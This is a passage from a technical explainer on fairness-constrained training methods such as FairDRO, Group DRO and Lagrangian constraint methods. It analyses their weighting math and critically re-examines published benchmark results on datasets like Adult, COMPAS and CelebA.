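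The size of the gap does not affect these weights. At $\rho=4$, error rates of 19.9% and 20.1% produce weights of −0.5 and 1.5, just as 10% and 30% do. If one training step reverses the order, the weights swap, and errors in the group that had been penalised now lower the objective. When the rates are equal, the formula divides zero by zero, and every allowed choice of weights gives the same sum. With more groups, the weights depend on the relative spacing of the losses but not on how far apart they are, so error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% lead to the same weights as 19%, 20% and 21%. FairDRO dampens these swings by moving its weights only part of the way to their new values at each update.

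Penalising the variance instead of the standard deviation avoids the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposed a penalty of this kind for the same purpose as Xie and colleagues. The gradient of $\bar L+\beta V$ gives group $a$ the weight

$$\frac1m\left(1+2\beta\,(L_a-\bar L)\right).$$

With two groups and $\beta=10$, a gap of 20 points again gives weights of −0.5 and 1.5, but a gap of 2 points gives weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The weights approach equality smoothly as the gap closes. The drawback is that this penalty puts only weak pressure on small gaps, whereas a penalty on the standard deviation keeps its full strength until the gap is gone.

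*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* also tested a minimax version, which sets a minimum for each weight instead of confining the weights to a ball, and found the variance penalty "simpler, stabler, and more effective". In one test, models sorted handwritten digits into low and high. Colour predicted the answer in both training sets, but the relationship reversed in the test set. The variance penalty reached a test accuracy of 68.7% and the minimax version 66.1%, a small difference given that results varied by one or two points. Both versions used the same differentiable loss for the weights and the gradient, so the comparison does not test FairDRO's use of true errors to set the weights.

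### When weights become negative

A group's weight is negative when its loss is more than $1/\sqrt\rho$ standard deviations below the mean. Among $m$ groups, no loss can be more than $\sqrt{m-1}$ standard deviations from the mean, and a loss is that far away only when all the other groups are equal. Every weight therefore lies between

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho(m-1)}}{m}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1+\sqrt{\rho(m-1)}}{m}.$$

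Weights can be negative once $\rho$ exceeds $1/(m-1)$. Once $\rho$ exceeds $m-1$, at least one weight is negative unless all the losses are equal.

| Number of groups | Negative weights possible above | Negative weights certain above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $\rho=1$ | $\rho=1$ |
| 4 | $\rho=0.33$ | $\rho=3$ |
| 5 | $\rho=0.25$ | $\rho=4$ |
| 10 | $\rho=0.11$ | $\rho=9$ |

Between the two thresholds, whether a better-served group gets a negative weight depends on the pattern of losses. With four groups and $\rho=0.5$, if one group has a loss of 10% and the other three have losses of 30%, the better-served group has a weight of −0.06. If three groups are at 10% and one is at 30%, each better-served group has a weight of +0.15. Jung and colleagues searched values of $\rho$ from 0.01 to 100. At $\rho=100$, the weights for two groups are −4.5 and 5.5.

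A negative weight rewards errors. In the two-group example with $\rho=4$, raising the better-served group's error rate from 10% to 12% lowers the objective from 0.40 to 0.39, although nobody is better off. Williamson and Menon rule this out through an axiom called monotonicity, under which a higher loss for one group can never lower the objective. A theorem they take from mathematical finance implies that the mean plus $\sqrt\rho$ standard deviations satisfies the axiom only if it never exceeds the highest group loss. For equally weighted groups, this again requires $\rho\le 1/(m-1)$. (Williamson and Menon write that the standard deviation objective fails their convexity axiom. It is in fact convex in the group losses, so they probably meant monotonicity.)

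Negative weights also make the training problem harder. If every group's loss is convex in the parameters, a weighted sum with non-negative weights is convex too, but a sum with a negative weight may not be. This matters for logistic regression but less for neural networks, whose losses are not convex even with non-negative weights.

A developer who forbids negative weights gets the full penalty only while the formula's weights are all non-negative. For larger $\rho$, the largest weighted sum is less than $\bar L+\sqrt{\rho V}$. Once $\rho$ reaches $m-1$, the second player can put all the weight on one group, and the method becomes training for the worst group. In the two-group example, the sum then stays at 0.30 however large $\rho$ becomes. Duchi and Namkoong avoid this shortfall with high probability because they weight individual cases and shrink the ball as the number of cases grows.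 There is no such guarantee with only a few groups and a fixed $\rho$.

*Risk-averse Fair Multi-class Classification* (2025) and *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) keep the weights non-negative by using coherent risk measures, which satisfy monotonicity by definition, to combine group losses. One such measure, the upper mean-semideviation, penalises only losses above the average. In its simplest form and at full strength, it gives a weight of 0.25 to the group with a 10% error rate and 0.75 to the group with a 30% error rate.

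Jung and colleagues tested FairDRO with and without negative weights. For each version, they chose the $\rho$ with the lowest DCA among models that kept at least 95% of the ordinary model's accuracy. They measured accuracy as the average over all combinations of class and group.

| Dataset (number of groups) | DCA, non-negative weights | DCA, negative weights allowed | Accuracy, non-negative | Accuracy, negative allowed |
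| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult (2) | 5.76 | 1.99 | 81.5% | 79.2% |
| COMPAS (2) | 6.42 | 5.20 | 62.3% | 62.0% |
| UTKFace (4) | 13.75 | 14.25 | 78.4% | 79.5% |
| CivilComments (5) | 7.89 | 7.07 | 78.6% | 77.7% |

Only the improvement on Adult is clear. On the other datasets, the differences are similar in size to the variation between FairDRO's four runs, which had standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.4 points. The Adult result is also consistent with the algebra. With two groups and non-negative weights, the method cannot go beyond training for the worst group within each class, which had a DCA of 5.89 in the same experiment. Negative weights reduced the DCA well below that, but the lowest accuracy of any combination of class and group also fell, from 77.4% to 75.6%, so the reduction came partly from lower accuracy.

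Negative weights are easier to justify when the goal is to work in new settings than when it is fairness. In the coloured-digit test, a model trained for the worst group with non-negative weights was only 22.3% accurate because it still relied on colour. Ignoring that misleading clue meant accepting a higher training loss. In a fairness problem, the higher loss falls on people in the better-served group, with no guarantee that others benefit.

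### The spread and the largest gap

DCA measures the largest gap between groups, $\Delta$, while the identity penalises the standard deviation. The two are related by

$$2s\;\le\;\Delta\;\le\;\sqrt{2m}\;s.$$

The ratio of the gap to the standard deviation is smallest when half the groups are at each extreme, and largest when one group is at each extreme and the rest are exactly halfway between. With two groups, both limits are $2s$, so the gap is always twice the standard deviation, and penalising one is the same as penalising the other. With four groups, the gap can be anywhere from 2 to 2.83 standard deviations.

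This range is wide enough for the two measures to rank classifiers differently:

| | Error rates of the four groups | Average | Largest gap | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier 1 | 11%, 11%, 29%, 29% | 20% | 18 points | 9.0 points |
| Classifier 2 | 10%, 20%, 20%, 30% | 20% | 20 points | 7.1 points |

A penalty on the largest gap favours classifier 1, and FairDRO's objective favours classifier 2. A developer might reasonably prefer classifier 2, since it treats the two middle groups alike and DCA does not take those groups into account. The gap and the standard deviation are zero in exactly the same cases. If two classifiers have the same average error across $m$ groups, the one with the smaller standard deviation can have a gap at most $\sqrt{m/2}$ times the other's, which is 1.41 times for four groups and 1.58 times for five.

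Jung and colleagues prove a looser relation, in which the gap lies between $\sqrt2\,s$ and $\sqrt2\,m\,s$. For two groups, this allows anything from 1.41 to 2.83 standard deviations, although the true ratio is always 2. They then combine it with the identity in their Corollary 1, which states that the FairDRO solution also minimises

$$\text{average error}+C\sqrt\rho\;\mathrm{DCA}$$

for some constant $C$ between $\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2\,m$.

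The published range for $C$ is inverted. The identity adds $\sqrt\rho\,s$, and to write $s$ in terms of the gap, we divide the gap by its ratio to $s$. Jung and colleagues' bounds therefore put $C$ between $1/(\sqrt2\,m)$ and $1/\sqrt2$, and the tighter bounds narrow this to between $1/\sqrt{2m}$ and $1/2$. For two groups, $C$ is exactly $1/2$. In the example with error rates of 10% and 30% and $\rho=1$, this gives $0.20+0.5\times0.20=0.30$, which matches the table, whereas $C=\sqrt2$ would give 0.48. The error does not affect training, because the algorithm never uses $C$, but it would mislead a developer who wanted to know how strong the penalty is. For two groups with $\rho=4$, one point of DCA adds as much to the objective as one point of average error. Under the published range, it would add as much as 2.8 to 5.7 points.

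Even with the range corrected, the corollary can fail when there are more than two groups. The ratio between the gap and the standard deviation then varies from one model to another, so a single constant may not work for all of them. If classifiers 1 and 2 were the only ones available, FairDRO would choose classifier 2 for every positive $\rho$, while a penalty on the gap would choose classifier 1 for every positive $C$. The equivalence is therefore exact on Adult and COMPAS, which have two groups, but only approximate on UTKFace and CivilComments.

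### What the rewriting gains

The identity does not change the gradient by itself. Differentiating the penalised objective gives

$$\nabla\left(\bar L+\sqrt\rho\,s\right)=\sum_a q_a^*\,\nabla L_a,$$

with the same closed-form weights as before. (The weights that Wang and colleagues derived for VFair are the same formula, up to scale, with every person treated as a separate group.) If a developer computed both the weights and the gradient from cross-entropy on the same mini-batch, the minimax method and the penalty would take identical steps. The gain comes from treating the weights as separate quantities, because the developer can then calculate them with a different loss and on different data.

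Calculating the weights requires only the values of the group losses, not their gradients, so the weights can be based on the 0-1 loss. Jung and colleagues do this and use cross-entropy to update the model. They explain that the link to DCA holds only for the 0-1 loss. In the cross-entropy examples, one very confident error gives group A the higher cross-entropy (0.737 against 0.349), although group B has three times as many errors. At $\rho=4$, weights based on cross-entropy would be 1.5 for group A and −0.5 for group B, whereas weights based on the 0-1 loss would be the other way round. The negative weight in the cross-entropy version would reward errors in group B.

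Jung and colleagues give another reason when they compare FairDRO with constraint methods. Replacing error rates with cross-entropy (divided by ln 2) gives an upper bound on a weighted sum of error rates if all the weights are positive, but it gives no general upper bound on a gap between error rates. The bound on the weighted sum can fail if any weight is negative. For groups A and B at $\rho=4$, the weighted sum of error rates is 0.40, but with the very confident error in group A the supposed upper bound is only 0.22.

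The weights can also be recomputed from the whole training set, as Jung and colleagues do. UTKFace has at least 336 photographs for each combination of class and group. Using all of them, a measured error rate of 20% would have a standard error of at most 2.2 points, compared with 12.2 points in a batch of 128. Jung and colleagues say that DCA is too variable to estimate from a small batch. They also say that the minimax problem is easier to solve because the maximisation is linear and the minimisation is ordinary training with weights.

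They do not mention that fixing the weights before drawing the batch also removes the bias.

However, the batch gradient becomes noisier as $\rho$ grows. At the edge of the ball, the squared weights sum to $(1+\rho)/m$, compared with $1/m$ for equal weights. If individual losses vary by the same amount in every group, the variance of a batch estimate is $1+\rho$ times as large. With a batch of 128 and an error rate of 20%, the standard error of the weighted error rate rises from 3.5 points with equal weights to 7.9 points at $\rho=4$. A developer who wants strong equalisation may therefore need larger batches or smaller steps.

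## How does FairDRO train, and what did its tests show?

FairDRO sets the group weights from true errors, counted over the whole training set, and updates the model with cross-entropy on small batches. It reduced DCA more than a cross-entropy gap penalty did on all four datasets where the researchers compared them. Because the two methods differ in several ways, the comparison does not show which difference caused the larger reduction.

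### The training loop

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Jung and colleagues start with equal weights, $q_a^y = 1/m$ for each of the $m$ groups in every true class $y$, and repeat the following steps in each epoch:

1. Draw a mini-batch with equal numbers from every combination of class and group. Compute the average cross-entropy $\hat L_a^y$ of each combination and take a gradient step to lower
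$$\frac1K\sum_y\sum_a q_a^y\,\hat L_a^y,$$
where $K$ is the number of classes. Continue with new batches and the same weights until the epoch ends.
2. Run the updated model over all the training data and count the errors in each combination.
3. For each class separately, put the error rates into the closed-form formula from the minimax identity to get the best weights $q^{*}$.
4. Move the current weights part of the way towards them:
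$$q \leftarrow (1-\eta_t)\,q+\eta_t\,q^{*},\qquad \eta_t = 1-\frac tT,$$
where $t$ is the number of the epoch, counted from zero, and $T$ is the total number of epochs.

Because each class has its own weights, a group can have a large positive weight in one class and a negative one in another. For example, if groups A and B have error rates of 10% and 30% in the first class, and 22% and 18% in the second, then with the radius $\rho$ set to 4, the best weights are −0.5 for A and 1.5 for B in the first class, and 1.5 for A and −0.5 for B in the second.

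Researchers usually update the weights in Group DRO by multiplying each one by a positive factor and rescaling. This cannot produce a negative weight, so Jung and colleagues use the closed-form formula instead.

Counting the errors requires an extra pass through the data in each epoch, but this takes little computation compared with training because it needs no gradients. The language model in the tests trained for only three epochs, so the researchers updated the group weights every 100 batches. With 24 comments per batch, the model trained on 2,400 comments between updates, while the dataset has about 64,000. If each update covered all the training comments, counting errors took far more computation than the gradient steps.

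### What the smoothing does

With two groups and $\rho=4$, the unsmoothed weights are −0.5 and 1.5, and they swap whenever the worse-served group changes. If that happens at epoch 35 of 70, smoothed weights starting from the same values move only halfway, to 0.5 each. At epoch 63 they would move only a tenth of the way, so the rising weight would go from −0.5 to −0.3.

Smoothing therefore steadies the training and can also help keep the two groups roughly level. As the gap between them closes, the groups can keep alternating as the worse-off one, and the smoothed weights can settle at an intermediate value that holds them there. In a 70-epoch run, about half the value of the final epoch's weights comes from the previous eight updates.

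Jung and colleagues plotted the weights during training on COMPAS. Without smoothing, the weights kept oscillating as the groups' losses changed. With smoothing, they fluctuated at first, turning negative for the group with higher accuracy, and then settled as the gap in training accuracy closed.

No theorem guarantees that the weights will settle. An existing proof shows that, under certain conditions, unsmoothed updates bring the model's parameters close to a point where the gradient is zero. But it does not cover the weights, and it is for the case where the model and the weights are updated using the same loss, whereas FairDRO uses cross-entropy for the model and true errors for the weights.

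### A surrogate remains in the model step

FairDRO still updates the model with cross-entropy, because true errors have no useful gradient. It uses true errors only to decide which groups should count more.

Using cross-entropy in the model step is sensible as long as the group weights are positive, because that step is then ordinary training with some groups weighted more heavily.

With a negative weight, the model step can lower its objective by making a wrong prediction more confident, which is also one of the faults of the cross-entropy penalty. This does not change the error count, so the weights do not adjust.

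### Datasets and measures

| Dataset | Task | Groups | Cases | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Women, men | 45,000 | Logistic regression |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | Caucasian, non-Caucasian | 6,200 | Logistic regression |
| UTKFace | Age: under 20, 20 to 40, over 40 | White, Black, Asian, Indian | 22,000 | ResNet18, an image network |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Women, men | 200,000 | ResNet18 |
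| CivilComments | Toxic comment | Black, White, Asian, Latino, other (as mentioned in the comment) | 64,000 | BERT, a pretrained language model |

Jung and colleagues trained each method with four random seeds and averaged the results. They averaged accuracy over all combinations of class and group so that a trivial model would not score well. On Adult, a model that always predicts low income is right 75.2% of the time and has a DCA of zero, but its averaged accuracy is only 50%. For a fair comparison, they also changed every rival method's training loss to weight all combinations equally.

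Each method except the simplest has at least one setting that trades accuracy for fairness. In FairDRO, this setting is $\rho$. For every method, the researchers reported the lowest DCA it achieved while keeping at least 95% of the ordinary model's accuracy. On Adult, the minimum accuracy was 77.9%.

### Did the researchers choose the settings on test data?

Jung and colleagues probably chose their settings using the same test results that they publish. They describe separate test sets and report results from the last epoch, but they mention no validation set, which is data that developers hold back for choosing settings.

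This makes the published figures too good. If five settings have the same true DCA and each four-run average has a standard error of 0.5 points, the lowest of the five averages will typically be about 0.6 points below the true value. Every tuned method benefits, so the comparison doesn't necessarily favour FairDRO, but a lead of less than a point is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

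Three of the four FairDRO researchers later used a stricter procedure in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They chose settings on a held-out validation set and required at least 98% of the ordinary model's accuracy.

On COMPAS, the ordinary model had a standard deviation of 0.00 for both accuracy and DCA, which suggests that all four runs used the same training and test split. If so, the reported standard deviations reflect chance in training but leave out the uncertainty from the choice of test cases.

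Test cases are scarce in some combinations. The published accuracies for the worst-served combination on UTKFace are all multiples of a quarter of a point, which is what four runs on 100 photographs per combination would give. With 100 photographs per combination and an error rate of 20%, a perfectly fair classifier would have an average measured DCA of about 8 points from chance alone. If the researchers held out a fifth of the other datasets, the figure would be about 3 points on COMPAS and 1.3 on Adult. The methods were tested on the same cases, so some of this noise cancels when comparing them, but FairDRO's DCA of 1.99 on Adult is close to the lowest value the test could reliably detect.

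### FairDRO against cross-entropy penalties

The central experiment replaced FairDRO's minimax procedure with a direct penalty. One version penalised the largest gap between the groups' cross-entropies in each class, and another penalised their variance. The table gives DCA in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets.

| Training method | Adult | COMPAS | UTKFace | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
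| Ordinary training | 6.83 (81.95%) | 14.51 (63.29%) | 19.42 (78.83%) | 12.24 (78.12%) |
| Cross-entropy gap penalty | 4.86 (80.47%) | 8.55 (62.20%) | 17.58 (79.21%) | 9.79 (78.13%) |
| Cross-entropy variance penalty | 4.62 (80.10%) | 9.74 (61.99%) | 12.33 (77.25%) | Diverged |
| FairDRO | 1.99 (79.23%) | 5.20 (61.97%) | 14.25 (79.48%) | 7.07 (77.65%) |

The gap penalty reduced DCA on every dataset, by between 9% on UTKFace and 41% on COMPAS. FairDRO reduced it by 27% to 71%. Its lead over the gap penalty was about 3 points on each dataset, which is probably too large to be explained by chance variation between runs.

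FairDRO was less accurate than the gap penalty on three datasets, most noticeably on Adult. This does not fully explain FairDRO's lower DCA, because the selection rule would have allowed the gap penalty to lose just as much accuracy. No setting the researchers tried brought the gap penalty's DCA on Adult below 4.86 while keeping accuracy above 77.9%. But they do not list the range of strengths they tried for the two penalties, so a wider search might have found a better setting.

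Jung and colleagues write that FairDRO gave a better trade-off than either penalty on all the datasets. On UTKFace, however, the variance penalty reached a DCA of 12.33, lower than any FairDRO setting that met the accuracy floor. It was also 2.2 points less accurate, so the choice between them depends on how much accuracy a developer would give up for a smaller gap. On CivilComments, the variance penalty's gradients grew without limit and training failed.

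### Which obstacle mattered?

FairDRO was meant to overcome two problems, the noise in small batches and the mismatch between cross-entropy and errors. If batch noise were the main problem, the gap penalty should have trailed FairDRO most on the datasets with the noisiest batches.

| Dataset | False gap in a batch at a 20% error rate | Gap penalty's reduction in DCA as a share of FairDRO's |
| --- | --- | --- |
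| Adult | 8 points | 41% |
| COMPAS | 8 points | 64% |
| UTKFace | 25 points | 36% |
| CivilComments | 60 points | 47% |

There is no clear pattern. The penalty achieved a larger share of FairDRO's improvement on CivilComments than on Adult, even though the CivilComments batches were far noisier. Four datasets with different models and tasks are too few to rule out an effect of noise, but they provide little support for one.

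The UTKFace results also suggest that how a penalty combines the groups can matter as much as which surrogate it uses. The variance and gap penalties both used cross-entropy, but the variance penalty's DCA was 5.3 points lower. In each class, the variance penalty acts on all four groups, while the gap penalty acts on only two at a time, and in a small batch these are often the wrong two.

FairDRO differs from the variance penalty in at least four ways. Its weights depend on true errors instead of cross-entropy. It measures them on the whole training set, updates them once an epoch instead of at every step, and smooths the changes. (The description of the variance penalty also leaves it unclear whether the researchers penalised the variance itself or its square root, which is what the minimax identity contains.)

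A cleaner experiment would keep the rest of FairDRO fixed and compare four versions of the weight step:

| | Weights from one mini-batch | Weights from the whole training set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Based on cross-entropy** | Both obstacles present | Only the surrogate problem |
| **Based on true errors** | Only the batch noise | FairDRO |

Jung and colleagues tested only the bottom-right version. The variance penalty is similar to the top-left version but lacks the smoothing and the once-an-epoch schedule.

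The other ablations show that smoothing and negative weights also matter, at least on Adult. FairDRO's DCA there was 5.76 without smoothing (81.55% accuracy) and also 5.76 without negative weights (81.53%). Both versions still computed the weights from true errors over the whole training set, but their DCA was higher than that of either cross-entropy penalty, so overcoming the two obstacles was not enough on this dataset.

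Negative weights probably explain part of this result. A strong cross-entropy penalty in effect gives the better-served group a negative weight, so training can close a gap by making that group's predictions worse. FairDRO can't close a gap this way when it doesn't use negative weights.

The unsmoothed version could use negative weights, but perhaps not effectively. At a large radius, its weights would swap completely whenever the groups' order reversed, so the best usable setting may have been a small radius that left much of the accuracy gap in place. Smoothing mattered much less on COMPAS, where removing it raised DCA only from 5.20 to 5.50.

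On the other three datasets, FairDRO without negative weights still had a lower DCA than the gap penalty, by 2.1 points on COMPAS, 3.8 on UTKFace and 1.9 on CivilComments. Something other than negative weights therefore helps, plausibly the use of true errors to choose the weights.

Cross-entropy gives an upper bound when all the weights are positive, but this cannot explain FairDRO's success on Adult, because the version without negative weights had nearly three times the DCA of the full method. Jung and colleagues note that the bound also requires the weights to be the best response to the current losses, and smoothing usually breaks this condition.

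### Who gained and who lost

With two groups, the published averages are enough to work out how the better-served and worse-served groups fared. Within each class, the average accuracy lies midway between the two groups. Adding half the DCA to the overall accuracy therefore gives the better-served group's accuracy, averaged over the classes, and subtracting half gives the worse-served group's. (The better-served group can differ from class to class.)

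| Dataset | Training method | Better-served | Worse-served |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | Ordinary | 85.4% | 78.5% |
| | Cross-entropy gap penalty | 82.9% | 78.0% |
| | FairDRO | 80.2% | 78.2% |
| COMPAS | Ordinary | 70.5% | 56.0% |
| | Cross-entropy gap penalty | 66.5% | 57.9% |
| | FairDRO | 64.6% | 59.4% |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 92.9% | 78.7% |
| | FairDRO | 89.2% | 86.7% |

On Adult, FairDRO cut DCA by 71%, but it closed the gap by making the better-served group's predictions worse. That group lost 5.1 points of accuracy, and the worse-served group lost 0.3. The gap penalty did the same on a smaller scale.

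The results on the other two datasets were more encouraging. On COMPAS, the worse-served group gained 3.3 points and the better-served group lost 6.0. On CelebA, the worse-served group gained 8.0 points and the better-served group lost 3.7, so average accuracy rose.

Tan and colleagues designed their benchmark to detect the kind of result seen on Adult. They first tune an ordinary model, then prefer methods that narrow the gap without making any group less accurate than under that model. Most of the specialised methods they tested did not clearly outperform the tuned model once accuracy was taken into account. They also warn that giving every method the same optimiser and learning rate can make a comparison unfair. The FairDRO experiments did this within each type of data, so tuning these settings separately for each method might have made the ordinary models stronger.

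### Rivals that matched or beat FairDRO

Jung and colleagues compared FairDRO with nine other methods. The strongest were these:

- Label bias correction repeatedly adjusts the weights of the groups according to how unfair the current model is.
- FairBatch changes how many cases from each group go into a batch.
- MFD trains a network to imitate another network, the teacher, while penalising differences between the groups' internal representations.
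- The proxy-Lagrangian method puts a price on breaking a fairness constraint.

The table gives DCA, with accuracy in brackets. MFD needs a neural network, so it does not apply to the logistic regression models used for Adult and COMPAS.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS | UTKFace | CelebA | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label bias correction | 4.92 (81.2%) | 6.03 (62.0%) | 16.92 (75.6%) | 6.67 (89.0%) | 7.04 (75.9%) |
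| FairBatch | 5.75 (81.6%) | 6.71 (62.4%) | 15.92 (78.0%) | 10.62 (83.9%) | 18.91 (77.2%) |
| MFD | – | – | 16.08 (81.8%) | 4.44 (91.0%) | 11.36 (76.7%) |
| Proxy-Lagrangian | 2.55 (79.5%) | 6.73 (62.0%) | 16.42 (78.7%) | 1.46 (83.2%) | 10.38 (78.0%) |
| FairDRO | 1.99 (79.2%) | 5.20 (62.0%) | 14.25 (79.5%) | 2.57 (88.0%) | 7.07 (77.7%) |

FairDRO had the lowest DCA on three datasets, although some of the margins were small. On COMPAS, its DCA was 0.8 points lower than that of label bias correction, and both methods had standard deviations of about one point. On CivilComments, the two methods had practically the same DCA, but FairDRO was 1.8 points more accurate.

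On CelebA, the proxy-Lagrangian method had a smaller accuracy gap than FairDRO, with a DCA of 1.46 against 2.57, although Jung and colleagues write that FairDRO outperformed its rivals there. By the same calculation as before, the proxy-Lagrangian method was right 84.0% of the time for its better-served group and 82.5% for its worse-served group, both lower than FairDRO's figures. MFD had a larger gap than FairDRO but was more accurate for both groups, at 93.2% and 88.8%. A developer who cared about each group's accuracy would choose MFD, if training a teacher network first was feasible.

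On UTKFace, the proxy-Lagrangian method's accuracy was 78.7% at the setting Jung and colleagues selected, almost the same as the ordinary model's 78.8%. They attribute the method's "much lower accuracy" to a failure to find a good solution, which may be true of some of its other settings but doesn't fit this one.

The choice of measure also favoured FairDRO on UTKFace. Most of the competing methods were designed for equalised odds, which is stricter than a DCA of zero when there are three classes. Jung and colleagues also measured violations of equalised odds directly, by averaging the largest gap between groups over every pairing of true and predicted class. On this measure, FairDRO (11.06) and MFD (11.08) were effectively tied, and MFD was 2.4 points more accurate.

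The researchers also modified some of the competing methods. Label bias correction normally retrains the whole model many times, so to save computation they shortened each round of training to five epochs on the image datasets. This may have weakened the method.

The best argument for FairDRO is its consistency. It was first or a close second on all five datasets, using the same procedure for tables, photographs and text, while each rival fell well behind on at least one. The proxy-Lagrangian method, for example, did well on Adult and CelebA, but its DCA on CivilComments was 3.3 points higher than FairDRO's. FairBatch had a higher DCA there than ordinary training did.

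### Group DRO and separate weights for each class

Jung and colleagues also compared FairDRO with Group DRO, which trains to reduce the highest loss among the combinations of class and group. All versions in the table below use the same smoothed updates and take their weights from true errors on the whole training set. Each cell gives DCA, then the lowest accuracy of any combination.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS | UTKFace | CivilComments |
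| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 6.83 / 76.9% | 14.51 / 50.8% | 19.42 / 61.0% | 12.24 / 61.3% |
| Group DRO, all combinations together | 6.18 / 78.6% | 6.68 / 57.6% | 18.17 / 61.0% | 12.63 / 69.7% |
| Group DRO, each class separately | 5.89 / 77.7% | 6.41 / 53.6% | 14.50 / 63.8% | 9.16 / 71.5% |
| FairDRO, all combinations together | 1.62 / 77.5% | 6.28 / 55.9% | 20.75 / 45.8% | 8.85 / 63.7% |
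| FairDRO | 1.99 / 75.6% | 5.20 / 53.9% | 14.25 / 65.8% | 7.07 / 62.9% |

FairDRO had a lower DCA than standard Group DRO on every dataset, but Group DRO gave the worst-served combination higher accuracy on three of the four. Group DRO's advantage in that accuracy was largest on CivilComments, where it raised the worst accuracy by 8.5 points and average accuracy by 2.2, while leaving DCA about the same. FairDRO reduced DCA by 5.2 points but raised the worst accuracy by only 1.6. A developer who wants to help the people for whom the model is least accurate would have good reason to prefer Group DRO there.

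The table also shows the value of separate weights for each class. Suppose every group has an error rate of 10% on one age class and 30% on another. DCA is zero, but training with a single set of weights treats the difference between the classes as unfairness and puts more weight on the harder one. On UTKFace, FairDRO with a single set of weights had a higher DCA than ordinary training, and the worst-served combination's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 45.8%. On Adult, though, a single set gave a slightly lower DCA than separate ones.

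Applying Group DRO separately within each class, without negative weights, achieved 95% of FairDRO's reduction in DCA on UTKFace, 87% on COMPAS and 60% on CivilComments, but only 19% on Adult. This simpler method has no radius to tune, so it could not benefit from choosing the best setting on test data. On CivilComments, it was more accurate than FairDRO on average (80.0% against 77.7%) and much better for the worst-served combination.

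### Later work

Jung and colleagues presented FairDRO at the ICLR conference in 2023. Later papers more often cite it than rerun it. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) lists it in a survey of methods that reweight the training data but gives no experimental results for it there. The benchmark by Tan and colleagues includes Group DRO and a gap penalty but not FairDRO. Jung, Yu and colleagues also left it out of their 2026 comparison, although they retested four of the methods originally compared with it.

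Their results for those rivals show how much the test procedure can matter. The task was again to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs, with women and men as the groups, and the measure was the larger of the two classes' gaps. The ordinary model, which was trained without balancing the combinations, had a gap of 47.1 points. Its DCA was therefore at least 23.5, compared with 14.2 in the FairDRO experiments.

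MFD and label bias correction did well in both studies, but a simple reweighting method did much better in 2026 than in 2023. This method gives each combination a fixed weight based on its size. In 2023, it raised DCA from 14.2 to 15.5 points and reduced accuracy by 8.2 points. In 2026, it cut the larger gap from 47.1 to 24.2 points and reduced accuracy by only 0.4 points. The most likely reason is that the ordinary model in the FairDRO experiments already gave every combination equal weight, so the reweighting method had little to correct.

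## How do methods built on constraints use the true error rates?

A developer who uses a penalty chooses its strength and finds out after training how large a gap remains. A constraint instead lets the developer set the largest acceptable gap, and the training procedure adjusts the penalty's strength until the model meets that limit. This adjustment requires only the size of the gap, not its gradient, so it can use the true error rates.

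### One multiplier for each limit

Suppose a developer wants the error rates $e_A$ and $e_B$ of two groups to differ by at most $\delta$. This takes two limits, one for each direction, and each has its own Lagrange multiplier, a price on breaking the limit. The resulting objective is called the Lagrangian:

$$\tfrac12 e_A+\tfrac12 e_B+\lambda_1(e_B-e_A-\delta)+\lambda_2(e_A-e_B-\delta),\qquad \lambda_1,\lambda_2\ge 0.$$

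The model minimises this sum while the multipliers maximise it. After each round of training, each multiplier moves in proportion to the amount by which its limit is broken, but never below zero:

$$\lambda_1\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda_1+\eta\,(e_B-e_A-\delta)\}.$$

The table shows $\lambda_1$, which starts at zero, over four illustrative rounds with a limit of 5 points and a step size $\eta$ of 2. The other multiplier stays at zero because group A never becomes the worse-served group.

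| Round | Error rate, A | Error rate, B | Gap minus limit | New multiplier | New weights on A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | +15 points | 0.30 | 0.20 and 0.80 |
| 2 | 14% | 26% | +7 points | 0.44 | 0.06 and 0.94 |
| 3 | 17% | 22% | 0 | 0.44 | 0.06 and 0.94 |
| 4 | 18% | 20% | −3 points | 0.38 | 0.12 and 0.88 |

The multiplier rises while the gap is above the limit, falls while it is below, and stays the same when the two are equal. As in FairDRO, the result is a set of group weights, and a multiplier above 0.5 would make group A's weight negative. In FairDRO, the developer fixes the strength through $\rho$, whereas here it depends on how hard the gap is to close.

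Training for the worst group also fits this framework. It means minimising a ceiling $\xi$ subject to the constraint $e_a\le\xi$ for every group $a$. With multipliers $q_a$, the Lagrangian is $\xi(1-\sum_a q_a)+\sum_a q_a e_a$. If the multipliers don't sum to 1, changing $\xi$ can lower the Lagrangian without limit. They must therefore sum to 1, which makes them the group weights of Group DRO.

In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018), Cotter, Jiang and colleagues prefer constraints to penalties because a constraint keeps its meaning when a developer adds others. For example, requiring a classifier to find 80% of positive cases in India means the same thing however many other constraints there are. Penalty strengths interact, so adding a penalty can mean retuning all the existing ones.

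### When no single model will do

The multiplier may never settle. Suppose only two models are available. One has error rates of 5% for group A and 25% for group B, and the other has 20% for both. If the gap between the groups is limited to 5 points, the Lagrangian is lower for the unequal model when the multiplier is below 0.25 and lower for the equal one when it is above. The multiplier rises under the unequal model, which exceeds the limit, and falls under the equal one, which is within it. Training therefore switches between the two indefinitely.

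The developer can solve the problem by choosing between the models at random, using the unequal one for a quarter of decisions and the equal one for the rest. The expected error rates are then 16.25% and 21.25%, exactly 5 points apart. The average error is 18.75%, compared with 20% for the only single model that meets the limit. Training with a fixed penalty on the gap could not produce this mixture, whatever the size of the penalty, because it would yield one model or the other.

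However, choosing between models at random means that two applicants with identical records can receive different decisions, and that the limit on the gap between groups holds only on average. For example, a mixture could meet a limit of zero by using a model that is 20 points worse for group A half the time and one that is 20 points worse for group B the other half.

### The proxy-Lagrangian

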